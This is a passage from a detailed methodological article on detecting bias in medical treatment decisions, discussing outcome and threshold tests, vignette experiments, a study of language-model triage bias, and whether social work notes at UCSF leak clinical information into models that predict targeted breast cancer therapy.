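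This conclusion does not rule out unfairness. Chandra and Staiger distinguish prejudice from statistical discrimination, in which a doctor uses race or sex as an accurate guide to expected benefit. Delay may be one reason Black patients benefited less, since 43% of them reached hospital within six hours of the start of chest pain, compared with 54% of White patients. A doctor who responds to such delays may be making the best choice available, but slow ambulances are still a failure of the health system.

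Statistical discrimination can also be unfair to individuals. If an oncologist withholds daily pills from women in unstable housing and is right that they benefit less on average, an outcome test will show no prejudice. The decision is still biased against a woman who would have taken every pill.

### Estimating the threshold

Simoiu and colleagues try to estimate the minimum directly with a threshold test. They developed it for police searches, where success means finding contraband such as drugs or weapons. Their invented example shows why search and success rates are not enough. Officers search 71% of red drivers and find contraband in 39% of those searches, while they search 64% of blue drivers and find it in 44%.

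These figures fit a rule under which officers search red drivers when the chance of finding contraband is at least 30%, and blue drivers when it is at least 35%. That rule would be biased against red drivers. But if it is easier to tell guilty from innocent among blue drivers, the same four figures also fit a minimum of 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, which would be biased against blue drivers.

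The threshold test therefore adds a model of how drivers differ:

1. Each driver has a probability *p* of carrying contraband, which comes from a bell-like or skewed curve (a beta distribution) for that race and police department.
2. Officers search if *p* is at least *t*, the minimum for that race and department.
3. A search finds contraband with probability *p*.

Many combinations of curves and minimums would still fit the data for a single department. Simoiu and colleagues narrowed them down by assuming that race has the same effect on a curve's average and spread in every department, and that the department has the same effect on them for every race. They fitted all the departments together, using 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest police departments in North Carolina, and found that infra-marginality can make the ordinary outcome test misleading in practice.

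A medical version of the threshold test could use hospitals in place of police departments. Researchers would have to defend their assumptions about how patients differ, because those assumptions affect the results. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, object that the threshold test is sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone do not determine its estimates.

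### Combining two fallible tests

Gaebler and Goel propose a simpler method, a robust test that compares treatment rates and outcomes. It indicates bias against a group only if the group's members get the treatment less often *and* benefit more when they do get it. If the two comparisons disagree, the test is inconclusive.

The guarantee depends on an assumption called the monotone likelihood ratio property. Under this assumption, the ratio of group A patients to group B patients steadily rises, or steadily falls, as expected benefit increases. If it rises, group A is relatively more common among patients with more to gain. If doctors then require the same minimum expected benefit for everyone, group A will have both the higher treatment rate and the higher average benefit among treated patients.

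So neither a shared minimum nor a lower minimum for one group can give that group a lower treatment rate and a higher average benefit. If its patients generally had more to gain, a lower minimum would raise their already higher treatment rate, and if they had less to gain, it would reduce their already lower average benefit. The group must therefore have a higher minimum.

The robust test can give a wrong result in a version of the earlier example. Suppose 40% of group A have a 5% chance of benefiting, 30% have a 25% chance and 30% have a 90% chance. In group B, 20% have a 5% chance, 40% have a 25% chance and 40% have a 50% chance. If doctors treat everyone with at least a 20% chance, they treat 60% of group A and 80% of group B, and the average chances of benefiting among treated patients are still 57.5% and 37.5%. Group A gets the drug less often and benefits more, so the test wrongly indicates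 bias against group A. The test's assumption fails because group A is relatively more common at both the bottom and the top of the range.

Gaebler and Goel checked the assumption using data on online loans, law students' bar exams, reoffending by defendants and police stops. It held approximately in all four, and in simulations based on these data the test was nearly always right when it gave a conclusive result. None of the data were medical, though. The assumption is most doubtful where one group is much easier to judge than another. This may well be the case in a clinic that has years of records for its insured patients but only a single visit on record for someone without insurance.

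They then applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California law enforcement agencies in 2022. For searches, bias means a lower minimum, so a group facing bias would be searched more often, and a smaller share of those searches would find anything. The test indicated bias against Black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32, and was inconclusive in nearly all the other comparisons. The ordinary outcome test would have suggested that about a third of the agencies were biased against White people relative to Black people, which contradicts most other research.

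The robust test would be inconclusive on Chandra and Staiger's heart attack data, because women and Black patients got reperfusion less often but also benefited less from it. Chandra and Staiger reach the firmer conclusion that doctors were not prejudiced because they have detailed charts and assume more about how doctors choose. If those assumptions are in doubt, the absence of prejudice is unproven.

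### The outcomes nobody observes

A drug's benefit is harder to observe than the result of a police search, which is a problem for both outcome tests and risk-adjusted regression. If a woman takes letrozole and her cancer does not return, surgery alone might have been enough.

Researchers therefore have to estimate benefit by comparing treated and untreated patients who seem otherwise alike. Healthier patients may be more likely to get the treatment, so researchers again face the problem of measuring clinical need. They can check the overall estimate against trials, as was done for reperfusion, but Chandra and Staiger note that few trials estimate benefits separately by race or sex. Trials that estimate benefits separately by housing would be even rarer.

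Missing outcomes are also a problem because an outcome test relies on patients who got the treatment, while the patients whom doctors may have wronged mostly did not get it. Nobody can observe how those patients would have fared if treated.

Later events sometimes help show whether a decision was right. In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied whom emergency doctors tested for a heart attack. They trained an algorithm to predict each patient's risk and compared its predictions with the doctors' choices. Doctors tested many patients at predictably low risk, who gained little from the test. They also left patients at predictably high risk untested, and some of those patients later had serious heart problems or died.

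Those later events matter because the doctors might have had good reasons for not testing that weren't in the records. If so, the untested patients should have done well. The study also compared emergency shifts where doctors tested more readily with shifts where they tested less readily, a comparison that depends less on who the patients are. The study is strong evidence of error, but it doesn't establish bias against a group, because doctors who misjudge everyone equally would produce similar results.

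Anwar and Fang, in *Testing for the Role of Prejudice in Emergency Departments Using Bounceback Rates*, use a simpler event, a return to the emergency department. They count how many patients came back within 72 hours after doctors there ran diagnostic tests and sent them home. If doctors send one group home too readily, more of its members should come back. Return visits are easy to count, but patients with a family doctor may go to that doctor instead, so access to other care could affect the comparison.

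### Actors with chest pain

Researchers can avoid the problem of missing outcomes by running an experiment to test whether doctors would choose differently if the patient's identity were different. In a vignette study, they write a medical case, change only the patient's identity, and randomly assign doctors to the different versions. Clinical need is the same in every version, so the researchers don't have to measure it.

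The best-known example is *The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians’ Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization* (Schulman, Berlin and colleagues, 1999). Doctors use this procedure to look for blocked arteries. The researchers recruited 720 primary care doctors at two medical conferences. At a computer, each doctor watched a recorded interview with a patient who had chest pain, read some test results, and decided whether to refer the patient for the procedure.

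The patients were eight actors, one for each combination of race (Black or White), sex and age (55 or 70). They wore identical gowns, followed the same scripts and made the same hand movements. Patients of the same age also had the same insurance and occupation. The researchers combined these identities with three types of chest pain, two levels of risk and three stress test results to make 144 cases. Five doctors assessed each case. They knew the study was about clinical decisions but not that it was mainly about race and sex.

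Schulman and colleagues reported an odds ratio of 0.6 both for women compared with men and for Black patients compared with White patients. Many news reports took this to mean that doctors were 40% less likely to refer women and Black patients. The White House held meetings about the findings, according to California Healthline's *Minority Health*.

The actual gap was much smaller. Doctors referred 90.6% of White men, and 84.7% of women and of Black patients. Odds divide the share of patients whom doctors refer by the share whom they do not:

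- 90.6 / 9.4 = 9.6
- 84.7 / 15.3 = 5.5

The ratio of these odds is 5.5/9.6, or about 0.57. This is close to the article's 0.6, which came from a model that included other variables. But the ratio of the referral rates is 84.7/90.6, or 0.93, so doctors were 7% less likely to refer these patients. *Science Journalism and How To Present Probabilities* points out that a reader who took 60% of 90.6% would have arrived at a referral rate of about 54%.

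Odds ratios and ratios of rates are nearly the same for rare events. When an outcome is common, the odds ratio is further from 1 than the ratio of rates, as Cummings explains in *The Relative Merits of Risk Ratios and Odds Ratios*. Here the outcome was very common, since doctors referred about nine patients in ten.

Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch made this criticism in the same journal five months later. Dartmouth Medical School's *Dartmouth Researchers Urge Caution in Communicating Results to Public* (1999) presents it as a lesson for journals and reporters. California Healthline reported that Schulman's team and the journal's editors agreed that the odds ratios had been confusing.

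The averages for "women" and "Black patients" were misleading in another way. Doctors referred White men, Black men and White women at the same rate, 90.6%, but referred Black women about 79% of the time. That lower rate alone produced both the apparent effect of sex and the apparent effect of race.

A gap of about 12 percentage points for Black women is still substantial. With 180 doctors in each group, it is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The doctors' medical knowledge about women cannot explain it either. They judged heart disease somewhat less likely in women than in men, which matches its known prevalence, but they referred White women as often as men.

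The small number of actors is a more serious weakness. Only two of the eight were Black women, and about 90 doctors watched each of them. If one of these actors seemed less worried or less believable, her manner would look like an effect of race and sex. A stronger design would use many actors for each identity, or written cases that differ by a single word.

### How far a vignette reaches

Doctors in a conference booth have no real patient to harm, which could make them less careful than usual. But they also have no queue of people waiting, and bias may have more influence on a tired doctor in a hurry. Some participants may also behave better because they guess what the researchers are looking for. The size of the effect in a booth is therefore a poor guide to its size in a clinic.

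The doctors who take part may also be the wrong ones to study. Chandra and Staiger note that a small set of doctors provides much of the care for minority patients. A conference sample consists largely of other doctors, whose reactions to a Black patient may have little to do with the treatment that most Black patients get. Schulman's participants were also generalists. In *Race and sex influence catheterization referral*, he said he would expect specialists to act similarly because "they all trained together", but that is a guess, and oncologists are even further removed from the doctors he studied.

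Chandra and Staiger's main objection is that actors playing patients have no treatment outcomes to measure. If doctors treat two actors differently, the experiment cannot show whether real patients like them would benefit equally. This objection is strong when the actors differ by sex, which can affect how a drug works. It is weaker when the difference is an eviction or temporarily staying with a friend. These could change whether a patient manages to take her pills, but they don't change her tumour, and a vignette can state that she has never missed a dose.

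Such an experiment would be fairly simple for UCSF's question. Researchers could give oncologists a case with a fixed stage and receptor status, and vary one sentence about housing or family support. The UCSF notes would be a good source of realistic sentences. A difference in prescriptions would show that the sentence can sway oncologists, which an AUROC cannot show. The experiment would not measure how often such information had swayed prescriptions for the 2,496 patients in the study.

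### An experiment on AI triage

A recent experiment combines altered records with known outcomes, but it tests language models rather than people. It concerns triage, in which emergency staff decide who needs care first. Philip Jarrett and colleagues published the study in *npj Digital Medicine*, and UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes it.

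The researchers used records from emergency departments at Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They paired patients whose conditions had looked about equally severe on arrival, and asked three open-source models which patient was more likely to get worse and should have priority. When the records contained no social or stigmatizing details, all three models identified the higher-risk patients at rates well above chance.

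When they then added information about age, mental health, substance use or past emergency visits, the models often changed their choices. Some of the largest effects came from describing patients as frequent visitors or mentioning past psychiatric emergencies. In some cases the added details led a model to give lower priority to a patient who later deteriorated seriously.

Knowing the outcomes makes this more informative than an ordinary vignette study. If a model moves a patient down the list and she then deteriorates, the change was a mistake in her case, regardless of the statistics for similar patients. Schulman and colleagues could not identify such mistakes because their patients were actors, who had no medical outcomes to check.

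However, some of the wording changes also altered the medical facts. One compared "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". The second phrase is more stigmatizing, but it also describes a patient with a greater immediate risk of overdose and infection, so a model may be responding to that clinical difference. The higher risk would hardly justify lowering her priority, but it makes it harder to attribute every change to stigma.

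Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Artificial Intolerance* that stigmatizing language in clinical notes skews language models' decisions. Both studies test models for bias, not doctors' past decisions. UT Southwestern compares the pattern with how staff treat patients they call "frequent flyers", and the models may have learned it from human writing. But a model's reaction to a phrase is not evidence that a particular nurse or oncologist reacted the same way.

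### Why cancer drugs are a hard case

Chandra and Staiger chose heart attacks partly because the outcome is clear and comes quickly. In their data, fewer than 70% of patients survived a year. Nearly all heart attack patients go to hospital, and staff make most of the decisions during the emergency. Chandra and Staiger contrast this with cancer, where two patients with the same disease may choose different treatments because they feel differently about side effects.

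Breast cancer outcomes are also hard to study for other reasons. Most patients with localized disease survive for many years, so a study needs either many patients or a long follow-up. The UCSF label also covers drugs with different purposes. Tamoxifen may prevent a cancer from returning after surgery, while palbociclib may slow one that has already spread. A lower chance of recurrence and a month without progression can't be measured on the same scale, and a patient may reasonably refuse either drug if the side effects are bad enough.

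A rough calculation shows that an outcome test at UCSF could detect only large differences. Suppose a quarter of the 2,496 patients had serious social difficulties, the same share of them got a targeted drug as in the whole cohort, and about 90% of all patients survived the study period. The difference in survival benefit between patients with and without serious social difficulties would have a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points, so a 95% range would extend more than 6 points either way, even if the researchers had measured clinical need perfectly.

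Such a test could detect a double standard only if the drug helped one group far more than the other. Pooling data from many hospitals would reduce the error, as would studying a single drug for a single kind of tumour.

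## Whether social work notes are free of clinical information

Treating the UCSF model's accuracy as a sign of unequal treatment requires assuming that the social work notes contain no information about clinical need. Sun and colleagues describe the notes as "without detailed diagnostic or therapeutic information". That may be true of most of them, but a model can use even a single word, such as "metastatic", which means that a cancer has spread.

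### What UCSF's social workers write about

A later UCSF study, *Computational identification of salient cancer care topics and themes* (Benson, Rajkumar and colleagues, 2026), examined the content of 106,676 social work notes on 25,341 cancer patients. An algorithm grouped the roughly two million sentences in these notes into 15 topics by similarity. Two annotators read 250 random sentences from each topic and agreed on a label, which the researchers then refined with the help of three large language models.

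| Topic | Share of notes |
|---|---|
| Cancer and its treatment | 61% |
| Documentation, logistics and services | 54% |
| Duties of clinical social workers | 54% |
| Caregiver support and care coordination | 50% |
| Family dynamics | 38% |
| Social history and barriers to care | 34% |
| Mental health evaluation | 11% |

Cancer and its treatment was the most common of the 15 topics, with keywords such as "metastatic", "chemotherapy", "tumor" and "transplant". Benson and colleagues found that sentences on this topic were more about clinical facts, such as how long a course of treatment lasts, than about how patients were coping.

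This and Sun and colleagues' finding that fewer than 10% of notes mentioned drugs can both be true, because the two figures count different things. For example, a social worker's note that a patient with metastatic disease will start chemotherapy after surgery records her stage and two treatments without naming a drug, so neither of the study's checks on drug names would catch it.

If a tenth of the notes named a drug, all of them belonged to treated patients, and each one revealed the treatment, while the other notes were useless for prediction, the AUROC would be roughly 0.57. Drug names therefore could not have produced 0.721, even without masking, unless the long notes that Sun and colleagues used mention drugs much more often than the rest. Clinical wording in six notes out of ten could contribute far more.

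However, a note counted toward the 61% if even one sentence was on the topic, and the notes averaged 19 sentences. If one sentence in 20 concerned cancer or its treatment, and such sentences fell at random, 62% of 19-sentence notes would contain at least one. A typical note could therefore be almost entirely about social matters. But one clinical sentence may be enough for a model to make its prediction, and Sun and colleagues generally used each patient's longest note, which is more likely to contain one. At the same rate, 87% of 40-sentence notes would.

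The figure also doesn't apply directly to the breast cancer study. Benson and colleagues covered all cancers, and several of their leading keywords ("myeloma", "leukemia", "stem") relate to blood cancers. Their notes date from 2018 to 2024, so only about half fall within the period Sun and colleagues studied. All of the notes were written after a cancer diagnosis. Benson and colleagues also warn that their method assigns even filler and template phrases to topics.

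In an earlier study, *Topic modeling on clinical social work notes* (2024), Sun, Zack and colleagues examined 950,000 UCSF notes from 2012 to 2021, the same years as the prediction study. Notes on patients with tumours often contained the words "oncology", "chemotherapy" and "tumor". The researchers found a similar pattern for other diseases, such as the word "arthritis" in notes on patients with musculoskeletal disorders.

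The prediction study gives weak evidence that medical wording mattered. When Sun and colleagues deleted keywords by topic, they reported that medical topics had relatively little influence, except for the broad topic "medical factors", whose keywords include "treatment", "surgery", "symptoms" and "diagnosis". Deleting words only from the test notes is an unreliable method, but the result doesn't show that the model ignored medical content.

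Strictly speaking, then, the premise that social work notes contain no clinical information is false. It is still unclear how much the clinical information in breast cancer patients' notes helps to predict targeted therapy.

### How clinical need gets into social text

Social workers sometimes record medical facts in their notes. They read patients' charts and consult clinical staff, and Benson and colleagues list both among the duties that the notes describe. A social worker can easily copy a diagnosis from the oncologist's record into the first line of a note.

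A note can also describe the consequences of an illness or treatment without naming either. The topic of caregiver support includes conversations about hospice and end-of-life care, and the keywords for logistics include "lodging" and "lyft". After surgery for a HER2-positive tumour, many women receive trastuzumab by infusion every three weeks for about a year. A note about finding a driver every three weeks for the next year mentions no drug, diagnosis or procedure, but it strongly suggests this treatment. A request for a wig suggests chemotherapy, which women with triple-negative tumours more often have to rely on.

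Someone sorting these sentences by topic would probably put them under transport, family or body image. Privacy researchers face a similar problem when they remove names from medical records. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) points out that a patient's occupation, location, family relationships and history can still reveal sensitive facts after explicit identifiers are removed.

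Finally, the treatment itself can shape later notes. If letrozole makes a woman's joints ache too much for her to work, her note may be about employment and money. Daoud, Jerzak and Johansson (2022), in *Conceptualizing Treatment Leakage in Text-based Causal Inference*, call this treatment leakage. They define it as a link between the text *W* and the treatment *T* that remains among cases with the same confounders *U*:

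*W* ⊥̸ *T* | *U*.

Health records can refer to both the past and the future. For example, a social worker might write about last month's surgery and next month's pills in the same paragraph.

Length of follow-up also matters. A woman who attended UCSF for eight years had more chances to receive a targeted drug than a woman who died or moved away after six months. She also had time to discuss her fifth annual scan or returning to work with her social worker. A model could learn to associate these topics with treatment even if they had no bearing on any prescription. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* describes a closely related error, immortal time bias, which arises when follow-up starts before treatment, so that the treated group includes only patients who lived long enough to be treated.

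### Who has a social work note

Patients have social work notes only if they have been in contact with a social worker, and that contact is far from random. In *Predicting which patients with cancer will see a psychiatrist or counsellor*, Nunez, Leung and colleagues (2024) studied 47,625 patients at BC Cancer, which provides most cancer care in British Columbia. They used language models to predict, from the document of each patient's first oncology consultation, whether the patient would see a psychiatrist or a counsellor in the next 12 months.

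Psychiatrists saw 1.4% of the patients and counsellors saw 21.1%. The best model had an AUROC of 0.824 for psychiatrists and 0.784 for counsellors. A rule that looked for "psychiatrist" or "counsel" in the document had AUROCs of 0.542 and 0.553.

Words about depression and anxiety were useful predictors, as expected. But "myeloma" was among the ten most important terms for predicting whether a patient would see a psychiatrist, and the top ten for seeing a counsellor included "financ" and the name of a northern city, Prince George. Retired patients were less likely to see a counsellor. BC Cancer's counsellors also help with housing and transport, so their work overlaps with that of UCSF's social workers, although referral habits may differ.

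Sicker patients also tend to have fuller records. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) used anaesthetists' standard rating of physical health to compare the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Patients in class 4, who have life-threatening disease, had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as the healthy patients in class 1, and medication orders on 6.85 times as many days. Studies that require a minimum amount of data therefore select sicker patients. At UCSF, fuller records could also affect the label, because patients with more medication orders have more chances to count as treated.

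An invented clinic shows what selection can do to a prediction. It has 400 patients, and hardship is equally common among women with aggressive tumours and women with milder ones. Clinics refer women to social workers for either reason:

| Patients | Number | Number who see a social worker |
|---|---|---|
| Hardship, aggressive tumour | 100 | 70 |
| Hardship, milder tumour | 100 | 50 |
| No hardship, aggressive tumour | 100 | 50 |
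| No hardship, milder tumour | 100 | 10 |

Suppose a drug works only on milder tumours, and doctors give it to every woman who has one. Across the whole clinic, half of the women who face hardship get the drug, and so do half of those who don't. But among women with social work notes, 50 of the 120 who face hardship get it (42%), compared with 10 of the 60 who don't (17%). A model that predicted treatment using only the hardship recorded in these notes would have an AUROC of 0.625. Selecting women with notes has created a link between hardship and treatment, even though the doctors ignored hardship.

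Now suppose the doctors are biased, and give the drug to only 40% of the women with hardship who need it. In the whole clinic, 20% of women with hardship get the drug, compared with 50% of the others. But among the women with notes, 20 of the 120 with hardship and 10 of the 60 others get it, which is 17% of each group. The same model would have an AUROC of 0.5, and the researchers would miss a serious bias.

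The link among patients with notes could therefore be stronger or weaker than among all patients, or in the opposite direction, depending on why clinics refer patients to social work. To find out which is true at UCSF, researchers would also need the stage, tumour type and treatment of the breast cancer patients without notes.

### Signals that nobody meant to record

Data with no apparent medical meaning can indicate how sick a patient is. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied 272 kinds of laboratory test among 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests (86%), having the test ordered was associated with the patient's odds of being alive three years later, whatever the result.

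They then compared how well a test's result and its timing predicted survival, where timing meant the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test. Of the 174 tests where either kind of information improved on predictions from age, sex and race, timing was the better predictor for 118 (68%). For example, patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am had a three-year survival rate of 85.4%, lower than the rate for patients tested at 4 pm whose count was low (93.0%) or high (91.4%). Doctors seldom order a blood test in the middle of the night unless they think the patient is ill.

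The hour of a test reflects a clinician's judgement about a patient's health, even though it has no effect on that health. Researchers can easily misread this signal. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, researchers first attributed a daily rhythm in critically ill patients' glucose levels to the body clock, but later work showed that the rhythm came at least partly from staff testing sicker patients more often.

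Social work notes have similar features. A long note, a bedside visit or three telephone calls in a week may each be a sign of a crisis. Researchers could test how much these features matter by training a model only on the number, length, type and dates of the notes. If its AUROC came close to 0.72, there would be little reason to attribute the original score to descriptions of patients' lives.

Removing the obvious words doesn't remove a signal either. In *Write It Like You See It*, models used redacted nursing notes to distinguish Black from White patients, with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.78 at two hospitals. After the researchers removed the 25 most predictive words for each race at the first hospital, the AUROC there was still 0.73.

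Human readers could not find the signal. The researchers showed 42 physicians ten notes each. The physicians identified the patient's race correctly 54% of the time and described about three-quarters of their answers as complete guesses. So when an expert reads a sample of notes and finds nothing suspicious, that gives little assurance that a model will find nothing either. The outside clinician who checked 50 UCSF notes could count drug names reliably, but probably could not have recognised every trace of receptor status or stage.

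The causes of the differences in wording are often unclear. Some of the predictive words were medical, such as "sickle" for sickle cell disease, which is more common in Black patients. But nurses also mentioned bruising and paleness more often for White patients, with no obvious clinical reason. The researchers suspect that nurses may miss these signs on darker skin, but say they cannot establish this from their analysis. The word "difficult" was more common in notes on Black patients, but it could describe either the patient's behaviour or a "difficult stick", meaning veins that are hard to get a needle into.

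The same study also gives some support to the suspicion of bias. Using real nursing notes, the researchers simulated a treatment that eligible Black patients received 30 percentage points less often than eligible White patients. A model trained on the notes, without references to race, recommended the treatment to Black patients nearly 10 points less often. If UCSF's oncologists treated patients differently because of their circumstances, a model could plausibly learn this from the notes. But it could also learn about clinical need from the same notes, so researchers need checks that distinguish the two.

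### Dates, masks and negative controls

The simplest check is to use only notes from before the treatment decision. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) advises excluding data from after the event, where necessary, for prediction models generally. The check is feasible at UCSF. Researchers there alter the dates in the records to protect patients, but Benson and colleagues shifted them patient by patient, which should preserve the order of each patient's events.

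Untreated patients' notes need a cut-off date too. Otherwise the treated patients would have notes only from their first weeks of care and the untreated patients would have notes from the whole decade, and a model could tell the groups apart by that difference alone. Researchers could use only each patient's notes up to the first appointment with an oncologist. Accuracy might also fall just because there is less text, so researchers should compare it with the accuracy of a model trained on an equally large random selection of notes.

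A cut-off at the date of the prescription would be too late, because patients and staff often discuss a treatment before anyone orders it. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) describes the same problem in predicting hospital discharges, where signs of planning can appear in progress notes before the formal discharge. Filtering by date and deleting obvious terms does not reliably remove such clues, and *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) adds that documentation habits vary between clinicians and institutions. An earlier cut-off reduces the problem but can't remove traces of clinical need, because the patient already had the tumour before she saw an oncologist, and even early notes can reflect its effects.

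Researchers can also mask all clinical content, including drugs, diagnoses, procedures, symptoms, clinic names and references to appointments. Sun and colleagues suggest using a large language model to mask drug information more thoroughly, and the same approach could also mask the other clinical content. Researchers should then retrain the prediction model on the masked notes, so that unfamiliar gaps in the text don't affect its score.

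Masking a word can still reveal the treatment. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) discusses studies in which certain words in a text define the treatment. If treated documents contain one such word and untreated documents contain none, a mask in its place identifies the treated documents perfectly. Deleting the words leaves no mask, but it loses information about word order and context.

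It is also hard to know when to stop. Daoud and colleagues show the cost of removing too little or too much, in a simulation where a treatment had a true effect of 5. They generated documents in which some paragraphs depended on the treatment and others on a hidden confounder, then used the text to adjust for the confounder:

| Text used for the adjustment | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| None | −2.3 |
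| Whole documents | −7.0 |
| Documents without the paragraphs affected by treatment | 3.5 |
| Documents without those paragraphs or the ones about the confounder | −2.9 |

Using the whole documents gave a worse estimate than using no text, because the documents revealed the treatment almost perfectly. Removing the right paragraphs brought the estimate much closer to 5, but removing too many was about as bad as having no text. Daoud and colleagues knew which paragraphs to remove because they had generated the paragraphs themselves. In real social work notes, the sentence about a driver for every third Tuesday is both social and clinical, so masking it to hide the patient's treatment also removes a fact about her support.

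The most informative check is a negative control, in which researchers use the same notes to predict something that a biased prescription could not have caused, such as receptor status or stage at diagnosis. If the notes predict receptor status, they must contain information related to clinical need.

The result can also show roughly how much of the original score this information explains. Let *a* be the chance that the treatment model gives a randomly chosen patient with some other tumour type a higher score than a randomly chosen patient with a triple-negative tumour. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the shares of untreated and treated patients whose tumours are triple-negative. If the model's scores contain no other information about treatment, its AUROC for treatment is

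½ + (*a* − ½)(*q*₀ − *q*₁).

Suppose, as in the earlier upper limit for UCSF, that 42% of untreated patients and no treated patients had triple-negative tumours. If *a* were 0.65, tumour type would give an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.15 × 0.42), or about 0.56. This covers a little over a quarter of the distance from 0.5 to 0.721, so other factors, such as stage, age or social circumstances, would have to explain the rest.

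Receptor status is an imperfect negative control. Hormone receptor-positive tumours are less common among Black women, and notes can reveal race, so even purely social text could predict receptor status slightly. Researchers should therefore check whether the notes predict it better than race and age do. Stage is harder to interpret, since poor access to screening can lead to a late diagnosis. If notes about poverty predict stage, the prediction may reflect an earlier disparity as well as present clinical need.

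A negative control also needs enough patients. In a UCSF test set of 250, about 25 women would have triple-negative tumours, and an AUROC of 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.06. A result near 0.5 could easily occur even if the true value were 0.6. Rotating the test set so that each of the 2,496 patients was in it once would reduce the standard error to about 0.02.

| Check | AUROC near 0.5 | AUROC well above 0.5 |
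|---|---|---|
| Predict treatment from notes before the decision | The original score came mostly from later notes | Effects of the drug are not the main explanation, but clinical need could be |
| Predict treatment from notes with all clinical content masked | The useful wording was clinical, or masking removed social wording along with it | Social circumstances predict treatment, or clinical traces survived the masking |
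| Predict receptor status or stage from the same notes | The notes contain little information about that fact, if the test was precise enough | The notes contain information related to need, which could explain part of the original score |

The checks are more convincing together. If masked notes written before the decision predicted prescriptions well but could not predict receptor status, stage or age, it would be hard to attribute the accuracy to clinical need. If they predicted tumour type about as well as they predicted prescriptions, the case for bias would be much weaker. Neither result would show whether the oncologists treated patients fairly.

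### Why a more accurate model would not strengthen the case

If a repeat of the study raised the score from 0.72 to 0.85, the increase could come entirely from better detection of clinical need, so it would not by itself be stronger evidence of unequal treatment. A higher score is quite likely, because researchers today could use much more capable models than Sun and colleagues had. Benson and colleagues have already used GPT-5 to label topics in UCSF's social work notes.

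The two invented clinics with the same treatment rate show this. At the fair clinic, a model that used only the phrase "ride to chemotherapy" had an AUROC of 0.66. If a stronger model could combine that phrase with dozens of weaker clues to identify exactly which patients needed the drug, its AUROC would be 0.91, although the clinic's decisions would be just as fair. At the unfair clinic, the notes already identified every patient in unstable housing, so a stronger model could do no better than 0.53.

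Any text has a lowest possible error rate for predicting treatment, known as the Bayes error. Better models come closer to it by using whatever information the text contains, including information that researchers would rather exclude. Neubrander and colleagues therefore warn that richer representations of a text can separate treated from untreated cases even where the underlying confounders could not.

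The UCSF scores are consistent with this but don't prove it. Sun and colleagues attribute GatorTron's lead over UCSF-BERT to its size and its larger amount of clinical training data. A model trained on many clinical notes has had more chances to learn which everyday details go with which illnesses. But ClinicalBERT, which was also trained on clinical notes, reached only 0.627, and the test set was too small to establish most of the differences between models.

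An improvement in accuracy would be better evidence of social influence if the stronger model predicted prescriptions better than the older one but did not improve at predicting receptor status, stage or age. Researchers who report a higher score for predicting treatment should therefore also report the scores for predicting those facts from the same notes and patients.

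## Whether the prediction survives when clinical need is held fixed

Even if social work notes predict receptor status and stage, part of the UCSF model's accuracy could still come from patients' circumstances. To check, researchers can compare patients who have the same clinical need. If doctors prescribe on need alone, the notes can't help predict which of these patients get the drug. At the invented fair clinic, the AUROC of 0.66 would fall to 0.5 within each level of need.

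Every version of this comparison must use only notes written before the treatment decision, because later notes can reveal the treatment no matter how closely researchers match the patients.

### Testing only patients who should get the drug

The simplest check is to restrict the test to patients for whom guidelines recommend a particular drug, then see whether the notes predict who received it. For trastuzumab, researchers would keep only women with HER2-positive tumours. A model that had done well only by inferring HER2 status from the notes would no longer do well, because everyone in the test has the same status. *Disparities in Breast Cancer Care* (2024) lists other pairings of drug and patient group, such as CDK4/6 inhibitors for hormone receptor-positive tumours and PARP inhibitors for women with BRCA mutations.

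Researchers should also train a new model on the restricted group. The UCSF model was trained to distinguish women who took any targeted drug from women who took none, so it may rely mostly on clues to tumour type. If it predicted poorly among HER2-positive women, the notes might still contain social information that it had not learned to use.

A single marker rarely determines who should get a drug. Trastuzumab can weaken the heart, so a note that a woman gets breathless on the stairs could predict, for a good medical reason, that she didn't receive it. *Machine learning for chemotherapy decision-making in breast cancer using large language model* (2026) lists tumour size, grade and lymph node involvement as criteria for chemotherapy, alongside receptor and HER2 status. Experts also sometimes disagree. According to *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* (2026),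 specialists at the St. Gallen breast cancer conference vote on what to recommend where the evidence is ambiguous or conflicting.

Restricting the analysis to patients with the same clinical need also leaves few patients. If 15% of the UCSF cohort had HER2-positive tumours, about 374 women would qualify, and a tenth of them would form a test set of 37. If 31 of the 37 received trastuzumab and 6 did not, an AUROC of 0.5 would have a standard error of 0.13, and a model would have to score above 0.75 for researchers to rule out chance. It would be better to study hormone-blocking pills in women with hormone-receptor-positive tumours. About 2,000 women would qualify, and if 200 of them did not receive the pills, cross-validation across the whole group would reduce the standard error to about 0.02.

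### Matched test sets

Researchers can hold several facts fixed by choosing test patients who match on all of them. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) used this method in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* to find out what a model had learned from hip X-rays.

Researchers collected 23,602 X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, 3% of which showed a fracture according to radiologists' reports. Their model detected fractures with an AUROC of 0.78. But the same kind of model could identify the scanner almost perfectly from the image and predict whether the doctor had ordered the X-ray as a priority (AUROC 0.79). Patients with fractures differ from other patients in age and weight, and hospitals handle them differently, so the model might have identified likely fracture patients from these differences without detecting any broken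 bones.

To check, the researchers kept all 207 test images with fractures and selected about as many without. They first selected the images without fractures at random, then chose the one most similar to each fracture image, matching on more variables each time. They did not retrain the model.

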